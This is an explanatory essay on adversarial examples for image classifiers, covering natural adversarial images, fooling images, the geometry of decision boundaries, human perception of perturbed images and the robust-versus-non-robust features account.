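These images are unaltered photographs of real scenes, so they are recordable and depictable, but they are unlikely under the source of ImageNet's training data. A standard measure of the difference between two image collections was about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's test images, but only 0.99 between two ordinary parts of ImageNet.

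Whether the pictures in ImageNet-A are adversarial examples depends partly on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for pictures that fool a classifier, as an attacker would, but they selected the pictures instead of changing them. The search makes ImageNet-A similar to the on-manifold examples of Stutz and colleagues, which are ordinary test errors found by deliberate search.

### Why possible scenes tend to need visible changes

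In these experiments, the examples that most certainly show possible scenes are the least like the altered panda, because their changes are easy to see. Anyone can tell an overturned bus from an upright one. The changes are larger partly because the attacker has fewer things to adjust. An attacker can set 150,528 numbers separately in a 224 × 224 image, but only six for a pose and nine for the triangle of light. Changing any of those few numbers alters many pixels together, some in ways that help the attack and some not, so the total change has to be larger to have the same effect.

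This also explains why the tendency has exceptions. Paint gives the attacker nearly as much freedom as pixels do, and some of Athalye and colleagues' perturbations were invisible. With paint, the trade-off arises because the pattern has to work under varied conditions, such as a wider range of viewpoints or inaccurate printing. An attacker with a fixed camera and a very precise printer would need to give up less.

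Resistance to one kind of example also doesn't bring resistance to the other. Adversarial training helps against faint perturbations, but the adversarially trained network did slightly worse on ImageNet-A than the ordinary one. The best encoders have come close to human accuracy on ImageNet-A, yet Malik and colleagues could still reduce LLaVA's accuracy to zero with perturbations of ε = 8. These are different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that natural errors and errors caused by faint perturbations depend on at least partly different weaknesses. The misclassified bus is therefore weak evidence about the perturbed panda. The turtle is better evidence, because Athalye and colleagues found its pattern by the same kind of search that is used to find faint perturbations.

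## Images that only a classifier recognises

Every input discussed so far, from the altered panda to the overturned bus, is a picture of something. Most arrays in pixel space aren't pictures of anything, but a classifier scores them too, often with very high confidence. Calling them impossible would exclude most of the inputs a classifier can score.

### Pockets or regions

Researchers disagreed early on about how misclassified images are arranged. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers (fractions), which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a number picked at random is almost never rational. If so, a network could do well on test images and still misclassify images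 very close to nearly all of them.

Szegedy and colleagues' results with handwritten digits were consistent with this view. The networks misclassified every adversarial digit when the typical change was about 0.06 of the pixel range. They still classified 51% of digits correctly under random noise more than 15 times as strong, which left the digits hardly readable. But Szegedy and colleagues admitted that they did not deeply understand how often adversarial images occur.

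*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates such a classifier with a rule for recognising positive numbers that accepts positive irrational numbers and negative rational ones. The rule is right about almost every number picked at random, but there are errors arbitrarily close to each one. Tanay and Griffin ask why a network would learn such a strange rule. A standard network couldn't learn a rule like this exactly, because its scores change continuously with the pixel values, so any image it confidently mislabels is surrounded by a small region of images it also mislabels.

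Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these regions are broad, because a perturbation only has to point roughly the same way as the gradient and be large enough. When they moved a handwritten 4 steadily in the gradient-sign direction, the wrong labels held over wide ranges of ε, the size of the perturbation. They also thought that finely scattered pockets couldn't explain why separately trained models make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit, their labels matched 84.6% of the time.

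"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests of classifiers on random noise. A network trained on digits was given 10,000 arrays of noise, and assigning any digit a probability above 50% counted as an error. The network made this error on 98.35% of the arrays, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A CIFAR-10 network made the same kind of error on 93.4% of noise arrays, and a linear classifier of digits on 59.8%. A radial basis function network, which is confident only near particular points that it has learned, never did. The paper also describes a digit network trained to make no such errors on random noise, though noise altered by a single gradient-sign step could still fool it.

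About two thirds of the values in the digit noise fell outside the 0-to-1 range the paper uses for digit pixels, so these arrays weren't admissible images. Later experiments with values inside the range gave similar results.

The CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly half of the misclassified noise "frog" and none of it "airplane". Yet one gradient step towards "airplane" produced that label for 24.7% of noise arrays, and the average success rate across the ten classes was 75.3%. The images that a network labels "airplane" can therefore occupy very little of pixel space and still lie close to much of it.

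### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that would get a confident label for each class in turn. They used an evolutionary search:

1. Start with random images and keep, for each class, the one with the highest confidence so far.
2. Pick one of the kept images and alter it at random.
3. Give the new image to the network. If it beats the current best image for any class, it takes that image's place.
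4. Repeat for thousands of generations.

One version of the search let each pixel value change independently. The other used a small function to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

| Network trained on | How the search built images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
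| MNIST | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Evolving each pixel independently was much less successful on ImageNet, but for 45 classes it still produced static that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Using gradients instead of evolution also produced mostly unrecognisable images, which the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

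The patterned images had some features of the classes they were assigned to. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal. A viewer who is told the label can often see the resemblance, but wouldn't have come up with the label themselves. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier learns where to separate one class from another, not how far each class extends. The region it assigns to starfish can therefore include images very unlike any photograph of one. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that the patterns came from the search method and weren't needed to get a confident label.

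On average, a second network with the same design but different random starting weights gave 64.4% of these images the same label. A network with a different design did so for about 20%.

Retraining with an extra class for fooling images reduced the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7% for the ImageNet network. For the MNIST network, new images still reached 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

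Fooling images aren't adversarial examples by Freiesleben's definition, because they have no true label for the network to get wrong. The error is the network's high confidence. It had to divide its probability among the classes it was trained on, but it could have divided it evenly. Most of these images depict nothing, so it also makes little sense to ask whether the depicted scene is possible. The images themselves can certainly be presented, though. Nguyen and colleagues entered some of their evolved images in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them.

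### The surroundings of a photograph

Static is far from any photograph, so these results don't show what surrounds a photograph. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks labelled correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label. They then repeated the search at right angles to all the changes already found, until they had 50 directions.

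The table converts their accuracy figures into the number of images, out of 100, whose label changed. Lengths are straight-line distances in pixel space, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

| Length of change | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
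|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |

For the ordinary network, the boundary is almost as close along the tenth direction as along the first. Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions, and the boundary was usually only slightly further away. Its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. They conclude that the boundary stays close throughout a large, continuous subspace, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

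The 50 directions that Paiton and colleagues used are a small part of the 3,072 available. For the ordinary network, up to 60% of the random mixtures in some subspaces met the boundary only outside the permitted pixel range, and they excluded those mixtures. The result is also weaker for digits, because the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of MNIST images.

Errors near a photograph can be rare and still form broad regions. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only about 13% of its length in any given 50-dimensional subspace, so random noise mostly misses the directions that cause errors. This is consistent with the very low error rates that Webb and colleagues estimated for small random changes. Szegedy and colleagues seem to have been right that random sampling seldom finds these errors, but wrong to picture them as finely scattered.

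Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, estimated how many confidently labelled regions surround a single image. He looked for one perturbation that would change many images at once, each to its own randomly chosen label out of 1,000. This worked for every image in batches of up to about 160. Suppose that each image has N confident regions around it, with labels scattered at random. A given region has the right label for one image with probability 1/1000, so a shared perturbation for n images should exist only if

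N · (1/1000)ⁿ ≥ 1.

With n = 160, N must be at least 10⁴⁸⁰. Fort gives only a rough estimate of 10 to a power in the hundreds. The perturbations were well above ε = 8, and the calculation treats the surroundings of different images as unrelated. It also doesn't show that the regions are separate, since two with the same label may connect elsewhere. Some regions are certainly long, because Fort found a perturbation that made a network label a picture of a bird "nematode", and the label stayed the same when he scaled the perturbation by any factor up to about 160. Photographs and random noise were equally easy to attack in this way.

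### The perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure everything that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. If p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c for image x, the set is

{x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where D is the number of pixel values. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of the class, clipping any value that leaves the permitted range. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. For CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million samples.

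They then estimated the number of dimensions in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples are uncorrelated between them, then

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Samples that vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of k. If one direction dominates, the ratio is close to 1.

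The other measure compares each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour with its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the chance that the second is more than m times as far away as the nearest is m⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is at least 10% further away about 15% of the time in 20 dimensions, and almost never in 500. The method finds the d that best fits the observed distances. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with d, so the large figures below are minimums.

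| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Neighbour estimate, network | Neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
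| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | at least 150 | about 24 |

An ordinary ImageNet network gave similar results to CLIP, with a participation ratio of over 130,000. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment", meaning that networks confidently assign exponentially many images to a class when people would not.

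CLIP doesn't give class probabilities, so the researchers measured how closely its internal representation of an image matches that of a caption. They also tried a meaningless caption, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The set of images that matched it had about as many dimensions as the set for bedrooms. All the sampled images looked like noise for every caption.

They propose that this excess of dimensions causes adversarial examples. If the images that a network labels "cat" fill most of pixel space, any picture of a dog must be close to one of them. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the sets had fewer dimensions in networks with higher robust accuracy. The search also had to move further from random noise to reach those sets. None of the networks had been designed to reduce the sets' dimensions. In the most robust networks, a few of the sets with the fewest dimensions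 yielded samples that people could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer.

### A worked example with an ellipsoid

Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the link between dimension and distance by treating the set of accepted images as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions inside a space of D. Pick a random image and place the ellipsoid's centre at random. Each pixel value of either has a variance of 1/12, so the squared difference between them averages 1/6 per value. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, nothing reduces this gap. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. The expected squared distance is therefore about

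(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In their example, the radii are spread evenly between 6 and 30, which gives R ≈ 19.3.

For CIFAR-10 images and d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6 ≈ 509. The second is zero, because √(20/6) ≈ 1.8 is well below R. Two random images have an average squared distance of 512, so the ellipsoid is hardly any closer to a random image than another random image would be.

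For d = 3,072, the first term disappears. The second gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, but the paper reports about 50. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, which ignores how thin the ellipsoid is in some directions. A random image sticks out much further in a direction where the radius is 6 than in one where it is 30. Finding the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 51, close to the reported value.

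The squared distance therefore falls about tenfold as the dimension rises from 20 to 3,072, but it is still too large for a faint perturbation to cover. Changing all 3,072 values by ε = 8 gives a squared length of only about 3, so the ellipsoid is roughly four times as far away as such an attack can reach. The example shows why dimension matters, but not why errors are so close in practice. For real networks with the most dimensions, the measured distance from noise fell almost to zero. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances were slightly shorter from photographs than from noise, at least for the truck class.

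### Whether the comparison is fair

The network's set contains every array that it accepts, but the human set contains only photographs. A fair comparison would also include in the human set the drawings, edited images and photographs with faint noise added in any direction in which people would still recognise a cat.

Adding noise hardly changes the participation ratio. Suppose that photographs of cats have a ratio of 10, and let q be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the pixel values. With independent noise on each value, the ratio becomes

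(1 + q)² / (1/10 + (2q + q²)/3,072).

If pixel values typically vary by 60 steps, random noise of up to 8 steps gives q ≈ 0.006 and a ratio of 10.1. Even noise as strong as the pictures' own variation would raise the ratio only to about 40.

The neighbour estimate, by contrast, would climb towards 3,072 with enough samples, because the nearest neighbours of a noisy photograph would be other noisy versions of almost the same photograph, which differ from it in every pixel value. By this measure, the human set could have as many dimensions as the network's. In the strict mathematical sense, any set of this kind has all 3,072 dimensions, even for a robust network, because an image that passes the threshold can change slightly in any direction and still pass. Both measures instead describe how samples spread out at a particular scale.

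The participation ratio is therefore better evidence of a gap, but it also has a problem. The samples begin as uniform noise, and the search stops as soon as the network accepts them. A million images of pure noise would have a measured ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. The measurement shows that an accepted image lies close to almost any noise image, but not how much of pixel space the accepted images take up. The uneven labels that Goodfellow and colleagues found suggest that this share differs greatly between classes.

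Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) made an earlier measurement in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, starting from a training image of a different class rather than from noise. The search could move only within a random flat slice of pixel space. A plane and a line in a room normally meet, because their dimensions add up to at least 3, while two lines normally miss. In the same way, the smallest slice that reliably meets a set indicates how many dimensions the set has. For every CIFAR-10 class, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, which implies that the set has more than 3,000. This supports the high figure for ordinary networks, although the search could move a long way within each slice.

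In the same study, Fort and colleagues found that more accurate networks, and those that coped better with corrupted images, had sets with more dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues, however, found fewer dimensions in networks that resist attacks. Both results can be true, because the studies measured dimension differently and looked at different kinds of robustness, but fewer dimensions can't be a general sign of a better network.

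The threshold may also explain part of the trend across the 18 networks. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of only 60% to 70%, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes most of those images. Ordinary networks often give such images 95% or more. The threshold is therefore much stricter for robust networks, which could make their sets look smaller and further away. The threshold for CLIP has a similar problem. Salvatore and colleagues required a match of 0.6, but a photograph of a cat scores about 0.3 against a simple caption, and white noise scores about 0.25.

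These problems cast doubt on the exact figures, but not on the basic contrast. For every class researchers have tried, there are images of static that ordinary networks confidently assign to that class and people do not.

### Number and possibility

A large set of images can still be extremely improbable. Nearly all the possible sequences of 1,000 coin flips have between 400 and 600 heads, but a coin that lands heads 90% of the time would produce a sequence in that range less than once in 10¹³⁰ attempts. It almost always produces one of the tiny minority of sequences with more than 600 heads. Natural images may be a similar minority of pixel space, and Wachter and colleagues could accept every count in this section and still hold that unreal images are improbable.

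The counts also do little to support Browne and Swift's argument that people live among unnatural images. Almost none of the arrays that a network labels "cat" has ever appeared on a screen. Anyone could display one, but that would be true even if there were only a few.

The number of bad inputs does matter to someone defending a classifier. There are too many to list one by one, as the 15 rounds of retraining on MNIST showed. An attacker also has less searching to do if acceptable images lie close to every starting point.

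CLIP can match many images to a caption that no possible scene would fit. The clearest example is the meaningless caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", which no scene could fit because its words don't describe anything. By both measures of dimension, the set of images that CLIP matches to it is about as large as the set for a bedroom.

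## What people see in adversarial images

People call the altered panda image a picture of a panda because they see a panda in it. If an image depicts whatever a competent viewer sees in it, a perturbation could change what the image depicts by changing what people see. Experiments with human viewers show that this sometimes happens. Most perturbations leave the original object clearly visible, some slightly sway people's judgements, and a few make people see a different object.

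### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations designed to fool networks also mislead people. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, since a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool a new one. They also blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then flashes of random black and white patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". At that speed people make mistakes even with unaltered pictures, so small effects are easier to detect.

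The perturbations were visible (ε = 32), so people might have made extra mistakes only because the perturbations made the images harder to recognise. Elsayed and colleagues used two controls to check this. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but almost never changed a network's answer. In the other, both answer choices were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog".

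Participants made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up, though the difference was borderline for pictures of spiders and snakes. In a later analysis of the same experiment, the error rate increased by 4 to 9 percentage points. When neither answer was correct, participants chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations influenced which class they chose and did not just degrade the pictures.

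Elsayed and colleagues conclude that they fooled people rather than changed the true class of the pictures, because viewers with no time limit generally still see the original animal or vegetable. They are checking hurried viewers' answers against those of unhurried viewers, so they have no way to show that an unhurried viewer is wrong. They accept that trying to fool unhurried viewers will require a better source of true labels than human judgement.

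### Unlimited time to look

Several of the same researchers then removed the time limit and used much fainter perturbations, from ε = 2 to ε = 16, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side. One version of an omelette photograph, for example, might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials participants had to say which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Both questions used the same pair of pictures, so nobody could score well simply by choosing the more distorted one.

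At perturbation strength ε = 2, 52% of the 389 participants' choices were the version that the perturbation favoured, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to design the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four strengths, people's bias was about 5 to 7 percentage points. Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 participants, found biases of 3 to 5 and 5 to 7 points.

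When participants instead had to say what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at ε = 16. People seem to have responded partly to faint changes along contours. In another experiment, participants tended to prefer the version whose perturbation contained stronger edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16).

These perturbations were probably more visible to people than the panda's because Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks together and required each perturbation to work when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. Elsayed and colleagues had noticed that a picture of a cat perturbed towards "dog" looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks.

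### Perturbations from resistant networks

Perturbations made with an adversarially trained network have a much larger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. They limited the straight-line length of the perturbation to 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, changes each value by about 20 steps out of 255, roughly two and a half times what ε = 8 allows. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure.

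With perturbations from a resistant network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal up to the same limit. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste doesn't explain the result, though even 800 milliseconds is brief.

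Veerabadran and colleagues did find an effect with ordinary networks. The two results are compatible, because a side-by-side comparison can reveal a bias far too weak to change anyone's answer about a single image.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether resistant networks place the boundaries between classes where people do. They used 1,008 pictures from an image generator, each designed so that two resistant networks would confidently give it different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

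Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The average had to be close to 50%, because the two networks being compared always disagreed and a person could agree with only one. But no network did much better than the rest, whereas the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Seventeen other resistant networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, matched people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. A perturbation that affects a network can therefore affect people too, even though people and the network classify many pictures differently.

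### Guessing the machine's label

Fooling images are patterns and static that networks confidently label as objects. They contain no original object for people to recognize. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the machine's label. In the first of eight experiments, participants saw 48 patterned images, each with the machine's label and the label of another image chosen at random. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time.

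Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed their data and calculated how often participants agreed with the machine on average.

| Pictures and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
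| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, choose among eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small visible patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an adversarial texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

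The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Matching the machine on two of the 48 pictures was enough to count as above chance, and half of those who matched it once also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the machine on at least half of the pictures.

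Agreement also varied widely between pictures. One fooling image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and many people chose that label. For 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was no better than guessing.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested ten of the pictures with four labels each, varying the alternatives to the network's label. Guessing would give 25%. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared the picture's visible features. For example, one picture contains a glowing orange curve, which the network labels "volcano". That label is easy to choose when the other options look nothing like an orange curve, but harder when they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

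The choice of images mattered as much. The evolutionary search had produced five images for each class, and a separate group of viewers picked the ones most and least like the class. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static images with a gradient method. Agreement on these was at chance overall, and no individual image was significantly above chance.

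Each team's design favoured its own result. Random labels are easy to rule out, whereas Dujmović and colleagues picked competing labels that suited the pictures. In a later experiment with images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, they based the competing labels on names viewers had suggested. Unsurprisingly, people then chose the machine's label less often than chance. The results suggest that people see colours and shapes that narrow down the options but seldom indicate a single class. The network picked one label out of 1,000 with over 99% confidence.

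Zhou and Firestone offer a similar interpretation. They distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier has to choose a label in either case. They also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda image, even if "gibbon" were one of only two options.

### Images that no longer show their original class

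Sometimes an attack changes a picture so much that the original label no longer fits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) found such pictures among standard CIFAR-10 attacks at ε = 8. Its best network, the most robust at the time, classified 7,371 of 10,000 attacked images correctly. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then labelled the other 2,629.

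The three people labelled about 64% of these correctly on average. If they had also labelled all of the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted that networks would also level off at about 90%, based on how robustness grows with network size and the amount of training data.

They judged an image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. They called 39% of these "deceptive", meaning most raters made the same mistake as the network. Many of the deceptive images clearly show an object of the wrong class. The other invalid images are "ambiguous" and show no clear object.

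The 90% figure is a rough estimate. All three people were on the research team, and they labelled the clean versions only after seeing the attacked ones, which may have made the clean versions easier. The network misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images even without an attack, so some were probably hard to begin with. The figure is also specific to this attack, which targeted the network. An attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further, while attacks on an ordinary network would probably lower it less.

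This can also happen with larger sets of classes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes two pictures attacked at ε = 8, a house changed towards "road" and a sea changed towards "mountain". A lecture audience chose the attacker's labels from a short list of classes. The demonstration was informal, but it raises the question of why such attacks count as successful.

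The usual definition of an adversarial example works badly when an attack changes what people see, because the altered picture keeps its original label. If everyone who looks at an altered picture of a horse sees a frog, a classifier that answers "frog" still counts as fooled, and it would have to answer "horse" to get a perfect score.

One remedy is to set the true label by what the altered picture shows. Neither deceptive nor ambiguous images would then be adversarial by Freiesleben's definition. But the bound ε is then not enough, because someone has to look at the pictures, as researchers sometimes do. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns and scored above 93% at every level of difficulty, which confirmed that the photographs still showed their original classes.

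Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. But they only checked images that the network got wrong, so removals could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 images counted as correct may also have lost their original class, which would make the network's label wrong. The attack would also find different perturbations for another network, and so produce a different set of invalid images.

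Someone could instead keep the original label because a horse was in front of the camera. A deceptive image would then be an adversarial example that fools people as well as the classifier. Elsayed and colleagues must allow for this, because if a mistake meant any departure from human judgement, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible.

People don't always agree on what an image shows. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated about 20,000 digit-like images near the boundaries between a network's classes. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, who could choose any digit from 0 to 9. People disagreed to some extent about more than half of the images, and some saw a 3 where others saw a 5. Each image received only about six answers, so a single careless response could create a disagreement, and the true share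 of ambiguous images may be lower. A standard network's uncertainty is a poor way to find the images without a clear true label, because it hardly predicted how much people disagreed (a correlation of 0.08). Retraining the network on human answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

### A nudge or a partial picture

In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, people's choices changed with the question, so the perturbation carries some information about cats that people can use. An omelette image perturbed towards "cat" could therefore be, very slightly, a picture of a cat. But people had to choose, so even a very small difference could affect their answers. If they noticed something cat-like in 4% of trials and guessed in the rest, they would choose the image perturbed towards "cat" in 4% + 48% = 52% of trials. A very weak preference for that image in every trial would give the same figure.

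If the perturbation had put a recognisable cat into a few of the pictures, the bias should be concentrated in those. Veerabadran and colleagues looked for such outliers and found little sign of them. The bias seems to be spread across many pictures, each of which people still label correctly when they see it alone. This fits better with the pictures resembling a cat than with their depicting one, in the same way that one potato can look more like a face than another without either being a picture of a face.

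People may often choose the target in a forced choice without recognising it in the image. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target animal 70% of the time, yet for some animals the images often didn't look convincing. Asking people what a picture shows, without offering any labels, would be a better test. Zhou and Firestone's "What is this?" experiment came close to this, but it gave people a list of 48 labels.

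By that standard, the deceptive CIFAR-10 images are the best candidates for pictures of something new, because most of the people who labelled them chose the same wrong class out of ten. Many of Gaziv and colleagues' altered photographs probably qualify too. In these cases, the depicted scene changes but is still possible.

The 2014 panda is at the opposite extreme. Its perturbation came from a single ordinary network and doesn't show up on an 8-bit screen. Zhou and Firestone point out that people's failure to see a gibbon may reflect the limits of eyes and screens more than how they recognise animals. Whatever the reason, nobody can see a gibbon in the image, so it depicts only a panda.

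## What the answer implies about what classifiers learn

People who disagree about whether adversarial images are real can also disagree about what a classifier's errors on them show. Someone who agrees with Wachter and colleagues can argue that training never constrained the network outside the space of real images, just as no student record constrained the law-school network at a race of −1.0. On this view, the error shows how the network extrapolates, but not what it learned about pandas. A reader who sides with Browne and Swift can reply that the altered image is real, so the error is evidence about what the network learned, like any other mistake.

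Both arguments assume that if we know whether the image is real, we also know whether the added pattern is real. Since 2019, researchers have tested the patterns separately.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that perturbations contain patterns that distinguish the classes in ordinary photographs, although people don't notice them. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with f scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

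- A feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) over the data is positive, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is *robust* if the average of y · f(x + δ) stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed δ for each image.
- It is *useful but non-robust* if the average is positive for unaltered images and the attacker can make it negative.

A faint pattern can be useful and non-robust. Suppose every image in one class contains a fixed pattern that raises or lowers each of 3,072 values by one step, and images in the other class contain its negative. If the values otherwise vary independently by about 60 steps, nobody could see the pattern. But averaging all the values, after flipping the sign of those the pattern lowers, reduces the variation to 60/√3,072, or about 1.1 steps. The sign of this average identifies the class 82% of the time. An attacker can reverse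 the pattern by changing each value by two steps, which reduces the test's accuracy to 18%. Pixel values in photographs aren't independent, so these numbers are only an illustration.

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

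1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every dog, for example, to the same other class.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the classifier gives it the new class.
4. Relabel the image as the new class. To a person, it still shows a dog and now has the wrong label.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on only these images and labels.
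6. Test the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered images with their true labels.

The CIFAR-10 perturbations had a length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 steps per value if spread evenly. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
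| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the new class is random, the visible content has almost no relation to the label, so the new classifier has to learn from the perturbations. The test photographs contain no perturbations, so what it learned can help only if ordinary photographs contain similar patterns that correlate with the correct classes. Random guessing would have scored 10% on CIFAR-10.

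The fixed rule makes the test harder. In training, the visible dog reliably predicts the new label, so a classifier that relied on visible content would mislabel nearly every dog in the test set. An accuracy of 43.7% means the faint patterns often outweighed the visible content. The result also answers the worry that the perturbations might carry a little visible content from the new class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some of this leaks through when the class is random, but under the fixed rule it would have to outweigh the visible dog.

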